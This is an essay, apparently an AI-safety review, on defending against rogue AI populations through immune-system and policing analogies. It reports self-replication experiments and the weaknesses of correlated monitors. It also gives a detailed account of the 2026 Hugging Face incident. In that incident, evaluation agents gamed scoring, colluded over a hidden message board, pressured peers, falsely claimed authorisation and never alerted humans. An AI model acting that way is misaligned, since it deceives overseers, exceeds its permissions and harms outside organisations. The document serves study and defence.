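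The immune-inspired work that reached the most customers came from IBM, where Jeffrey Kephart and colleagues designed a system in the 1990s to handle new viruses automatically. When a computer detected something suspicious, the system ran decoy programs for the virus to infect. It then extracted a signature from the infected decoys, checked that it was unlikely to appear in legitimate software, and sent it to other computers. Symantec took over IBM's antivirus business in 1998 and sold the technology to companies as the Digital Immune System. Antivirus companies still work in much this way, collecting suspicious files from customers, analysing them quickly at a central location and sending out updates. This central analysis has little in common with the way a body's cells work independently.

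Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997), in *Principles of a Computer Immune System*, argued that security will always be imperfect, and that designers should accept this and copy the body's use of many disposable, unreliable parts. They also noted that the comparison has limits, because an immune system only has to keep the body alive, whereas computer security also has to protect secrets, hold people accountable and ensure that programs do what they should. They considered the immune system's lack of confidentiality probably the most important limitation. A body can recover fully from an infection it detects late, but detecting the theft of a file does not undo the disclosure, and the same would apply to a stolen AI model.

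Somayaji and colleagues warned that engineers who imitate biology may overlook better solutions or copy assumptions that don't hold for computers. One of their designs treats each computer as a disposable cell, which works only if most of the computers are interchangeable. They also acknowledged that an attacker could gradually train an adaptive system to accept hostile behaviour as normal.

### Immune systems for AI agents

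One recent proposal, *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026), applies these ideas to AI agents through six layers of defence, from secure hardware up to the sharing of defences between agents. Its "vaccines" are rules or small changes to a model that block a particular attack. Before an agent uses one, a "Thymus Simulator" tests it against examples of harmless behaviour and rejects it if it blocks more than a set share of them, typically 1–5%.

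Even that limit could be too high. If 1% of harmless actions were blocked, an agent that takes 10,000 of them a day would have 100 blocked. The limit also applies to all of an agent's vaccines combined, so if each one independently blocks 1% of harmless actions, the agent can have only five under a 5% limit.

The attacks that motivate this design have been tested much more than the design itself. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which three false entries in an agent's memory controlled its choice of tools more than 70% of the time. They describe their own system as a conceptual framework and have run no large-scale experiments on it. Its main purpose is to stop outsiders from hijacking an agent. Shen and colleagues note that an agent with such defences but poor alignment might put its own preservation above human welfare. A rogue AI with this kind of immune system could resist correction.

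To find misaligned models, *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) recommends checking a model with methods that differ from those used to train it, because a model trained to pass one kind of test may pass it and still be misaligned. For example, developers who trained a model based on its answers could then examine its internal workings. This too is an untested proposal.

In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) called for a national "digital immune system" for the United States. Parts of it already exist. Banks use AI to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and email providers use it to catch phishing. The US defence research agency DARPA has run a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. The proposed defences for power grids and laboratories that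 make DNA to order are mostly still plans.

Writing patches faster would help only if people installed them. Slammer and Conficker both spread through flaws that Microsoft had already fixed, so the delay in installing patches did more damage than the delay in writing them.

### Defending each computer or the whole network

*Principles of Security* (Stacey and Bar-Yam, 2013), written for a US Navy study group in 2008, argued that the internet's design makes good security impossible. Police patrol the streets and immune cells patrol the blood, but the internet delivers any valid message to any computer and leaves that computer to defend itself. Attackers can practise on the weakest computers and use them to attack others. Malware also spreads by itself, while a defence reaches only the computers whose owners accept it.

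Stacey and Bar-Yam proposed security software that spreads by itself. They also proposed that routers, the machines that pass messages along, should block harmful ones. They conceded that the software would take some control away from computer owners and give malware new openings, and that the blocking would restrict what people can send.

The worms' histories support the diagnosis more than the proposed remedies. Conficker persisted because nobody could clean computers whose owners did nothing, and the working group succeeded where it could act on the whole network, by blocking domain names. But Welchia was self-spreading security software, and it did serious damage. Router filtering worked against Slammer once operators knew what to block, but most internet traffic is now encrypted, so routers can read a message's destination but usually not its contents.

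Automatic updates now provide part of what the two researchers wanted, because they deliver new defences to millions of computers without each owner having to act, but they can spread a mistake just as widely. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, more than a hundred times as many as Slammer is known to have infected.

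## Which advantages of police and immune systems would AI defenders have, and which would they lack?

AI defenders would start with far more resources than rogue AIs, as police and immune systems usually do against their enemies. They could also share fixes and examine evidence in ways that neither police nor immune systems can. But they would have less time to respond than police do, and many of them would share the same weaknesses.

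| Advantage | Police | Immune system | AI defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| More resources than the enemy | Usually | Yes | Yes, while lawful owners control most chips |
| Time to respond | Months or years | Days | Hours or days |
| Fast sharing of a fix | No | Not between bodies | Yes, for models they host |
| Varied defenders | Partly | Yes, between people | Little |
| Few false alarms | Courts correct some | Several safeguards | Hard while rogue AIs are rare |
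| Complete records | Rarely | No | On their own systems |
| Tests on copies of the enemy | No | No | Yes |
| Enemies who betray one another | Often | No | Uncertain |
| Ability at least equal to the enemy's | Yes | Often, by evolving during infection | Only while rogue AIs are no more capable |

### Numbers and resources

A state can hire more police, and a body can multiply the cells that recognise a pathogen. AI defenders would need computing power to expand in the same way, because a model does nothing until it runs on a chip. Developers and cloud companies own most advanced chips, and a later section covers whether they can stop rogue AIs from using them.

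Renting enough chips would be expensive for a large rogue population. A small but capable open-weight model needs a single data-centre chip, which rents for $1–2 an hour, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Renting one for each of the 100,000 rogue AIs in the Rogue Replication Timeline would cost $2.4–4.8 million a day. The AIs could steal computing power instead, but then the chips' owners might notice.

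Most aligned AIs will be writing code or answering customers, just as most citizens are not police officers. Suppose rogue AIs have 0.1% of all computing power and everyone else devotes 0.5% of theirs to defence. Everyone else then has about a thousand times as much computing power as the rogue AIs, but the part used for defence is only about five times as much.

The law restricts defenders but also gives them resources. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* notes that a defensive AI might have legal access to money, staff and help from the authorities. The AI's legal powers would depend on who ran it. A security company may have few legal options outside its clients' servers, and a police force can normally act only in its own country.

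### Speed of growth

At their 2022 recruitment rate, Mexican cartels would take more than six years to double in size even if they lost no members, which gives police time to investigate. Bacteria multiply much faster, but the B cells that fight them can keep up. Software can copy itself much faster than a gang can recruit, though a large AI model is harder to copy and run than an ordinary computer worm.

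The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on simplified versions of the separate steps in self-replication. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 such tasks, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Completing the whole sequence is harder, since a system with a 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI found that models struggled most with the later steps and judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had not seen any model try to replicate unprompted.

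Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They instructed each model to break into a second computer and install a working AI model there. Claude and GPT models can't access their own parameters, so they had to copy an open-weight Qwen model.

| Model | Released | What it copied | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen | 2 of 36 (6%) |
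| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | – | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

These figures leave out runs in which the model refused. If refusals counted as failures, GPT-5.4's rate would drop to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B's to 7%. A rogue AI would presumably not refuse, so the higher rates are more relevant here.

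In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a computer in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. Few police forces could coordinate across four countries that quickly.

The test conditions were much easier than real ones. Each target computer had one easily exploited flaw and no further defences, and the researchers told the models which computer to attack. The targets needed data-centre chips and, for the larger Qwen model, room for about 119 gigabytes of parameters. Air and colleagues thought finding computers both powerful and vulnerable enough would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

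Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would expose the attacker. Air and colleagues noted that transfers of this size are routine in AI data centres. Both may be right, since the traffic would stand out in an ordinary office, but such offices rarely have the chips to run these models.

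Smaller models could use more common hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models could, by the end of 2026, match the larger ones that already succeed in simplified tests, and that a population of small models might double in days.

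GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model that completed those tests without another model's help, has 744 billion parameters. It reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on the devices, which were deliberately left open. In another test, 15 television boxes working together produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

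Copies can also make up for a low success rate by trying again. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an AI-driven worm released into an isolated virtual network. Individual attacks often failed, but copies kept trying difficult targets until one succeeded. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a success rate of about 37% for a full attack, with ready-made tools to help with the copying. If repeated attempts were independent, at least one in five would succeed about 90% of the time.

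None of these experiments shows an AI population sustaining itself against real defences. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examined two studies from 2025 and called the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It found a substantial gap between completing separate tasks and replicating under realistic constraints.

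The experiments suggest how quickly defenders might have to act. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours in Palisade's online simulator. At that rate, the number of copies doubles about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes unlimited targets as weak as those in Palisade's tests, and the researchers call the result an upper limit. To stop such growth, defenders would have to remove half of the copies within 53 minutes of their creation. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect a break-in. If detection took that long, even a population that doubled every three days would outgrow removal, given enough targets.

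Aligned AIs can also multiply quickly, and their owners can give them chips, so they don't need to break into other computers. But they can match the speed of an attack only if they are allowed to detect and stop rogue copies without waiting for a person to approve each step.

### Sharing a fix

An AI company that discovers how attackers got one of its agents to work for them can correct the model and update every copy it hosts, perhaps within hours. It could also give other companies an example of the attack, so that they could prepare before it reached them. By contrast, one person's antibodies do not protect a stranger, and police forces often do not share their files with each other.

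This works only where the defender controls the copies. As AISI points out, a developer can't patch weaknesses in an open-weight model that runs on other people's computers. Software flaws that a rogue AI uses to spread are easier to fix, but computer owners still have to install the patch, and many had not done so when the Slammer and Conficker worms struck.

The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 is a reason to test an update on a few computers first, but a rogue population that doubles every three days would grow by 26% during a one-day trial. Defenders would need to decide in advance how much testing to skip in an emergency.

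### Diversity and shared errors

Immune genes differ between people, so a virus that escapes one person's T cells may not escape another's. Police forces vary less, but a gang that has bribed one agency may still face another with different officers and informers. By contrast, millions of AI agents can run on a few models, and a trick that works on one agent may work on every other agent running the same model.

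Using models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures were different.

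*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adjusted for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. In simplified form, its measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 85% of the time, their similarity is 0.57, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. When they used models as judges, the judges also gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own.

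*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that different models also gave very similar answers to open-ended questions, which can have many good answers.

None of these studies tested whether monitors miss the same rogue AIs, but even moderate overlap would make combining monitors much less effective. If five monitors each miss 10% of rogue AIs and their errors are independent, as with Forrest's random detectors, all five would miss only one in 100,000. But if half of the rogue AIs each monitor misses are ones that every monitor would miss, all five would miss about one in 20, and adding a hundred more monitors of the same kind would hardly lower that rate.

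Rogue AIs that are copies of one model would share weaknesses. Defenders who learned to detect one might find the rest, unless the copies noticed and changed their behaviour.

### Telling friend from foe

If rogue AIs are rare, most alarms will be false even with a very accurate detector, as happens when banks screen customers for money laundering. Suppose a million agents are running, of which 100 are rogue. The detector catches 99% of the rogue agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

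- true alarms: 100 × 99% = 99
- false alarms: 999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000

Only about 9% of the alarms are correct, so defenders who shut down every flagged agent would stop about ten harmless agents for each rogue one. If a person needed half an hour to investigate each alarm, investigating the alarms from one screening would take about 550 hours. If the screening ran daily and its errors were independent from day to day, then over a year it would wrongly flag about 31% of harmless agents at least once.

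A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent, as with the second signal that T cells need. A second detector with the same accuracy would then leave 98 true alarms and about one false one. If it repeated half of the first detector's false alarms, about 500 false alarms would remain, which is another reason to use different kinds of monitor.

Police face the same problem, and courts correct some of their mistakes, but slowly. False alarms may do less harm with AI agents, because an operator can often pause an agent, inspect it and resume its work. That is less true of an agent that runs a hospital's systems or a power grid.

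The only large real-world count comes from Anthropic's search of more than 141,000 test runs, which found three incidents of unauthorised access, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. A detector with the accuracy assumed above would have raised about 141 false alarms along with the three true ones. The runs were cybersecurity tests that were not properly isolated from the internet, so the rate may be a poor guide to how often ordinary agents go rogue.

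A real detector's accuracy might also vary with the task. AISI tested monitors designed to detect sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. On harder tasks, the monitors had trouble telling deliberate failure from honest mistakes and raised more false alarms. A rogue AI that took care to behave normally would be harder to catch than the examples used to test a detector.

### Complete records and tests on copies

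Police usually reconstruct a crime from witnesses, documents and other evidence the criminals failed to destroy, but an AI company can record every instruction its models receive and every action they take. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company used stored transcripts to discover that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations.

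But the transcripts did not prevent the incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* reports that nobody noticed the incidents until Anthropic's review, which began only after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. Records also stop when a rogue AI moves to a computer its developer does not control, so defenders would know how it escaped but not what it did afterwards.

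If defenders capture a copy of a rogue AI, they can run it thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. Police cannot rerun a suspect's decision to commit a crime. If a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 attempts at a task, 3,000 runs have a 95% chance of revealing the behaviour. Defenders can also try several ways to stop the copy before they use one against the whole rogue population.

Such tests may mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts for evidence that models were sandbagging on their own initiative and found none, but in a few cases models noticed the evaluation and acted differently. If a rogue AI did this consistently, repeating the tests would make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

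### Distrust among attackers

Police can offer a criminal a shorter sentence for informing on others, as Italy did with members of Cosa Nostra. This works because each criminal would rather go free than protect the group, and knows that the others feel the same. But copies of a rogue AI might all want the same outcome and not mind which of them survives, in which case offering to spare one copy would give it little reason to inform on the others.

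Copies of the same model do not always cooperate, though. In an Anthropic test, three instances of the same Claude model had to convert a shared program into three different programming languages. They deployed self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* adds that this happened within four hours and that the agents did not know the others existed.

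The agents in this test came into conflict because of their instructions, so defenders might be able to divide rogue AIs whose goals also come from separate instructions. If the goals come from training, every copy would share them. The agents also had no chance to recognise one another as copies and agree on a compromise.

Similarity between copies of a rogue AI could sometimes help defenders. An offer that persuaded one copy would probably persuade the others, so defenders could use a captured copy to find out which offers worked. The next section covers whether aligned AIs would report rogue ones.

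### Capability

Criminals are people, so police can usually understand their plans, and at least some detectives can understand even a clever gang leader. Pathogens do not plan, and the immune system often beats them because its antibodies evolve during the infection. Neither police nor immune systems face an enemy that keeps becoming more intelligent than the defenders.

Offensive ability is rising quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models were well above that trend.

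If defenders use the best models and rogue AIs run on open-weight ones, the defenders should be ahead. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind. If they lagged by the same amount in cybersecurity, the defenders could complete tasks about two to three times as long as the rogue AIs could. The defenders would lose that advantage if the rogue AI were the newest model, perhaps one that escaped from its developer before anyone else had an equally capable system. They would then have weaker models but probably far more computing power. No experiment described here shows how much extra computing power makes up for a weaker model.

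Defenders who are better at most things could still lose. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that several imperfect defences can add up to a strong one, unless winning in a single domain is enough for a takeover. In that case, a rogue AI that was exceptional at designing pathogens could win despite being mediocre at hacking. In a comment on the post, Seth Herd argued that defences of this kind apply to AI of roughly human ability but not to AI that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. He expected them to add months to years of safety.

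## Would aligned AIs police one another?

Italy learned who belonged to Cosa Nostra largely because insiders talked, and police everywhere rely on witnesses and informers. Defenders against rogue AIs may need informers too, because no central monitor can watch every interaction among millions of agents. Chassang draws this lesson from research on insurgencies, where civilians often know who the insurgents are and are more willing to tell a government that provides security and useful services. He suggests training AI agents to recognise bad behaviour in other agents, keep the evidence and report it clearly.

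Agents could also punish bad behaviour themselves by refusing to deal with whoever is responsible. Chassang built a model to test whether such refusals could keep a population of AIs aligned even with no humans in control.

### The farming game

In the model, half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and an AI agent runs each one. Every round has three steps:

1. Each farm plants and harvests its crop.
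2. Each barley farm meets a random hops farm, and each sees the other's rules. If both agree to trade, they make beer. If either refuses, neither gets any.
3. Each farm gives a share s of its beer to humans and invests the rest in growth.

Some farms then die and new ones take their place. A farm's chance of winning a new farm is proportional to its investment, and the new farm inherits that farm's rules. Giving beer to humans represents alignment, and it slows growth. A farm that gives away half its beer grows half as fast as an equally productive farm that keeps all of its beer.

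Simple altruism therefore fails. If every farm gives away half its beer and then one stops, the others still trade with it, so it grows twice as fast as they do and its descendants take over.

Altruistic farms can defend themselves by refusing to trade with farms that do not share. But a farm that shares and trades with everyone loses nothing by being lenient, because nobody checks whether it punishes others. Lenient farms can therefore spread, and they give selfish farms someone to trade with. A rule against trading with lenient farms has the same weakness, since nobody checks whether a farm follows that rule either. Chassang proves that no finite list of such rules is stable, because farms can always drop the last one without losing anything.

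A recursive rule closes this gap. Farms trade only with farms that follow all the same rules, including this one, so dropping any rule means losing partners. Let u be the share of selfish farms. A selfish farm can trade only with other selfish farms, so it grows in proportion to u. An enforcer trades only with other enforcers and gives away s, so it grows in proportion to (1 − s)(1 − u). Enforcers grow faster as long as

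u < (1 − s)/(2 − s)

If s is 0.5, the threshold is one-third. Selfish farms die out below it and take over above it. As with enforcement swamping, the same rules can lead to either of two stable outcomes.

### What persistent mutation does

The recursive rule stops rare invaders, but rules can keep changing, and chance may eventually carry selfish farms past one-third of the population. Enforcers starting from nothing would have to pass two-thirds, which is much harder. Chassang calculated the probability that the descendants of one mutant take over a population of N farms before another mutation occurs:

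- one selfish farm among enforcers: 1/(2 − s)^(N−1)
- one enforcer among selfish farms: ((1 − s)/(2 − s))^(N−1)

With s at 0.5 and 30 farms, these are about 1 in 128,000 and 1 in 69 trillion. If both kinds of mutation are equally common and very rare, the share of enforcers in the long run is at most

(1 − s)^(N−1)

which is about two in a billion.

But the long run can be extremely long. With 100 farms, the enforcers' eventual share is smaller still, but a selfish mutant has only about a 1 in 270 quadrillion chance of taking over. A large population that starts out aligned could therefore stay aligned for longer than anyone needs if mutations are rare and independent. If one shared flaw turned more than a third of the farms selfish at once, the population's size would offer little protection. For AIs built on a few models, such a shared flaw seems a greater danger than independent mutations.

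Chassang's remedy is pragmatic enforcement, in which farms apply their rules only when enough others do. With s at 0.5, one version that meets his conditions works as follows:

- While pragmatic farms are less than half the population, they trade with everyone and give humans nothing.
- Between half and two-thirds, they refuse to trade with selfish farms but still give nothing.
- Above two-thirds, they also begin to share, and they give the full half once their majority is large enough.

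Pragmatic farms then never grow more slowly than selfish ones, whatever the mix. If these are the only two types and mutations are rare and symmetric, the whole population is pragmatic at least half the time. But while pragmatic farms are in the minority, humans get nothing, and an observer could not easily tell pragmatic farms from selfish ones.

### Simulations with language models

Chassang also ran the game with 100 farms managed by an OpenAI language model, gpt-6-luna. Each farm started with a short list of written rules, including one to give humans at least half its beer. After every round, the model revised each farm's list based on recent results, and 40 farms were replaced. Chassang ran each version ten times, for 100 rounds each time.

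| Starting rules | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share only | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Share, and refuse farms that don't | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Share, with recursive enforcement | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Share, with pragmatic enforcement | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Enforcement helped, but the recursive rule gave humans hardly any more beer than the simpler one, because farms rejected so many trades. Pragmatic enforcement gave humans about a quarter more beer than either rule. With only ten runs each, that difference is borderline statistically significant, although a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, produced the same ranking. The pragmatic farms also departed from the theory, because they were told how much beer humans had received in the previous round and were supposed to keep sharing 30% even after trading with a selfish partner.

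Alignment declined in all four versions. By the last 20 rounds, farms in the first three gave humans only about 6% of their beer. Pragmatic farms gave a larger share throughout, but it fell too. Few farms abandoned sharing outright. More often, their commitments weakened, became conditional or were replaced by notes about which seeds grew best.

Random mutation also contributed to the decline. In each round, the program had a 25% chance, for each farm, of picking one of its ten rule slots and having the model write a new rule there. A given rule therefore had a 2.5% chance of being overwritten each round, and about an 8% chance of avoiding this for 100 rounds. Chassang chose high rates of mutation and replacement to make the simulations cheaper, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence about real AIs. Comparing the four versions is more informative because they all faced the same rates.

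### How far the assumptions hold

The farms can read one another's rules, but a rogue AI could lie about its own. Suppose a selfish farm fools each enforcer it meets with probability q, and alignment reduces output by a fraction s. While selfish farms are rare, they grow in proportion to q and enforcers in proportion to 1 − s, so enforcement fails if q is greater than 1 − s. A selfish farm needs to fool just over half the enforcers it meets if alignment reduces output by half, but more than nine in ten if it reduces output by a tenth. Reducing this loss would therefore also make aligned AIs better at policing one another.

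Companies can publish the principles they give their models, but outsiders cannot easily check whether an agent follows them, and a thorough check might expose trade secrets. Chassang suggests that agents could instead judge one another by their observed choices. But a rogue AI could then build a good record before it did anything wrong.

Refusing to trade with an agent also hurts it only if it needs trading partners. Chassang accepts that this kind of enforcement cannot work if production becomes highly concentrated. It would not work against a rogue AI that could steal what it needed, either.

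As Chassang says, it is optimistic to assume that mutations are symmetric, because there are many ways to weaken a principle and few to rediscover it. If farms lose the pragmatic rules nine times as often as they regain them, his argument guarantees that all farms are pragmatic at least 10% of the time, rather than at least 50%.

The model is too pessimistic for this question in one respect. Nobody in it can shut down a selfish farm, but real defenders could remove rogue AIs as well as refuse to deal with them.

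*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 working paper by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, models a world where humans stay in charge. As Chassang describes it, AIs compete in a decentralised economy, and those that promote themselves can spread because prices may not reflect what each AI contributes. Alignment fails there because the economy produces less and less of what people want, whereas in Chassang's game the farms can remain productive and keep the beer. So human control is not enough if people cannot tell which AIs are useful.

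### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

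The trouble began with tasks that could not be solved as intended, which ExploitGym puts at 30–40% of the total. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and found one another while doing so. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Most agents that knew about the attack joined it. On 11 July, participation among agents on the message board rose from about 20% to over 90%. A hostile group can grow very quickly by recruiting other agents, without making new copies.

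The 1,200 were not typical, however. They made up at most about 6% of the agents OpenAI had started, and many were already trying to cheat when they found the board. The attack therefore cannot show how many ordinary agents would join a rogue group. It is better evidence about the agents best placed to report such a group, because the 1,200 knew what was happening.

### How peers persuaded peers

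Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that its task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* reports that the message board changed some agents' reasoning and made them more likely to take risks.

This reasoning resembles pragmatic enforcement, in which agents also relax their principles when few others follow them. An agent that judges what is normal from the agents around it can badly misjudge the whole population. Nearly every agent on the board was joining in, but the attackers were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had started.

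Mistaken beliefs spread in the same way. An early agent wrongly told a later one that the scorer would check how agents had obtained their answers. The later agent believed it and organised hundreds of others to find ways around the check. Chassang compares this to bacteria, which can pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated bacteria on small rings of DNA. Ideas also spread between agents that were not copies of one another.

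Some agents put pressure on others. Wijk and colleagues describe recruiters that looked for agents with little computing budget left and urged them to ruin their own chances for the group's benefit. One agent hesitated over a risky experiment but decided to go ahead after another told it that the result would help hundreds and asked it to honour its commitment. Other agents falsely claimed to have authorisation, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

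OpenAI may have unintentionally encouraged this cooperation. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Agents that learn to help other agents also need to learn when they shouldn't.

### Refusals and reports

A few agents refused to take part. One concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and that it should stay away. Chassang quotes a second refusal from OpenAI's account, in which an agent called the attack "clearly unethical".

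Peer pressure also occasionally restrained agents. One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected had apparently found the leaked login details used in the attack, so it did not object to every security breach. Overall, Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

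No agent alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents (less than 0.5%) that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, some saw no way to do it, and others posted on the message board instead. In Chassang's terms, these agents could recognise bad behaviour but did not pass the information to anyone who would stop it.

The result might have been different if OpenAI had given the agents an obvious way to report problems and trained them to use it. A fair test would give agents such a channel, show them other agents misbehaving, and count false reports.

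Someone also has to act on the reports. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board but decided the evaluation did not need to stop. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's technical report, adds that a team had seen agents using a message board in late May and had not told senior staff. In early July OpenAI replaced the system that hosted the board, which erased the messages. New agents started on 7 July and were also exchanging messages within a day.

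OpenAI has since increased its central monitoring and now examines agents' written reasoning and tool use much more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. The agents tried hard to fool the automated scorer but seldom seemed to try to hide from people, and they often stated their plans openly in their reasoning. A monitor that reads this reasoning could therefore catch a lot of misbehaviour, as long as agents keep writing it honestly.

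### AIs as investigators

The investigation itself used AIs to check other AIs. Wijk and colleagues could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

These copies made the investigation possible, but they often took the point of view of the agent they were investigating. In one case an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst said the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved. The researchers found no sign that the analysts were lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. The number of agents that considered alerting humans comes from the same kind of analysis, so it is approximate.

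Using a copy of an AI to monitor it creates a conflict of interest, much like asking a suspect's identical twin to lead a police investigation. Using a different company's model would remove the most obvious conflict, though models from different companies still share many errors.

### Lessons from antibiotics

There have been other incidents like this attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Chassang uses the history of antibiotics to suggest how to avoid making such agents harder to control.

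Antibiotic doses too low to stop bacteria can still favour resistant strains. Similarly, agents that repeatedly meet weak safeguards can learn to get around them and pass on what they learned through files, prompts or code. A laboratory that tests agents behind poor security therefore puts everyone else at risk. Chassang recommends standard procedures for containing misbehaving agents and for keeping anything they wrote away from other agents. He also wants independent oversight of the riskiest experiments, as there is for research on dangerous pathogens.

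Doctors also hold some antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria have less chance to adapt to them. Chassang proposes keeping some of the most capable models out of general use for the same reason. These models could then monitor agents that have never had a chance to study them. This would cost developers revenue, and the reserve would lose its value if someone stole or published a comparable model.

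### Defenders that copy themselves

The body multiplies the immune cells that recognise an infection, and AI defenders might likewise copy themselves to keep up with rogue AIs. But the body feeds its immune cells and usually recognises them as its own. An unfamiliar program that copies itself between computers would look like an attack to a cloud company, even if it was there to help.

Friendly defenders could identify themselves with a digital signature that expires, which is better than a password because a password would probably leak. A trusted organisation would use a secret key to sign a statement containing each defender's unique number and an expiry time. Any cloud company could then check the signature with the matching public key. Each defender would shut itself down when its time ran out. A defender could also prove it was legitimate by showing that it was running on a recognised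 security agency's servers.

Choosing how long credentials last involves a trade-off. Suppose attackers steal one signed credential a day from a group of 1,000 defenders. If credentials last 30 days, a stolen one has 15 days left on average, so attackers will have about 15 working credentials at any time. If credentials last one day, attackers will have about half a credential on average, but every defender must contact the signing organisation daily, and a day's outage there could disable the whole defence.

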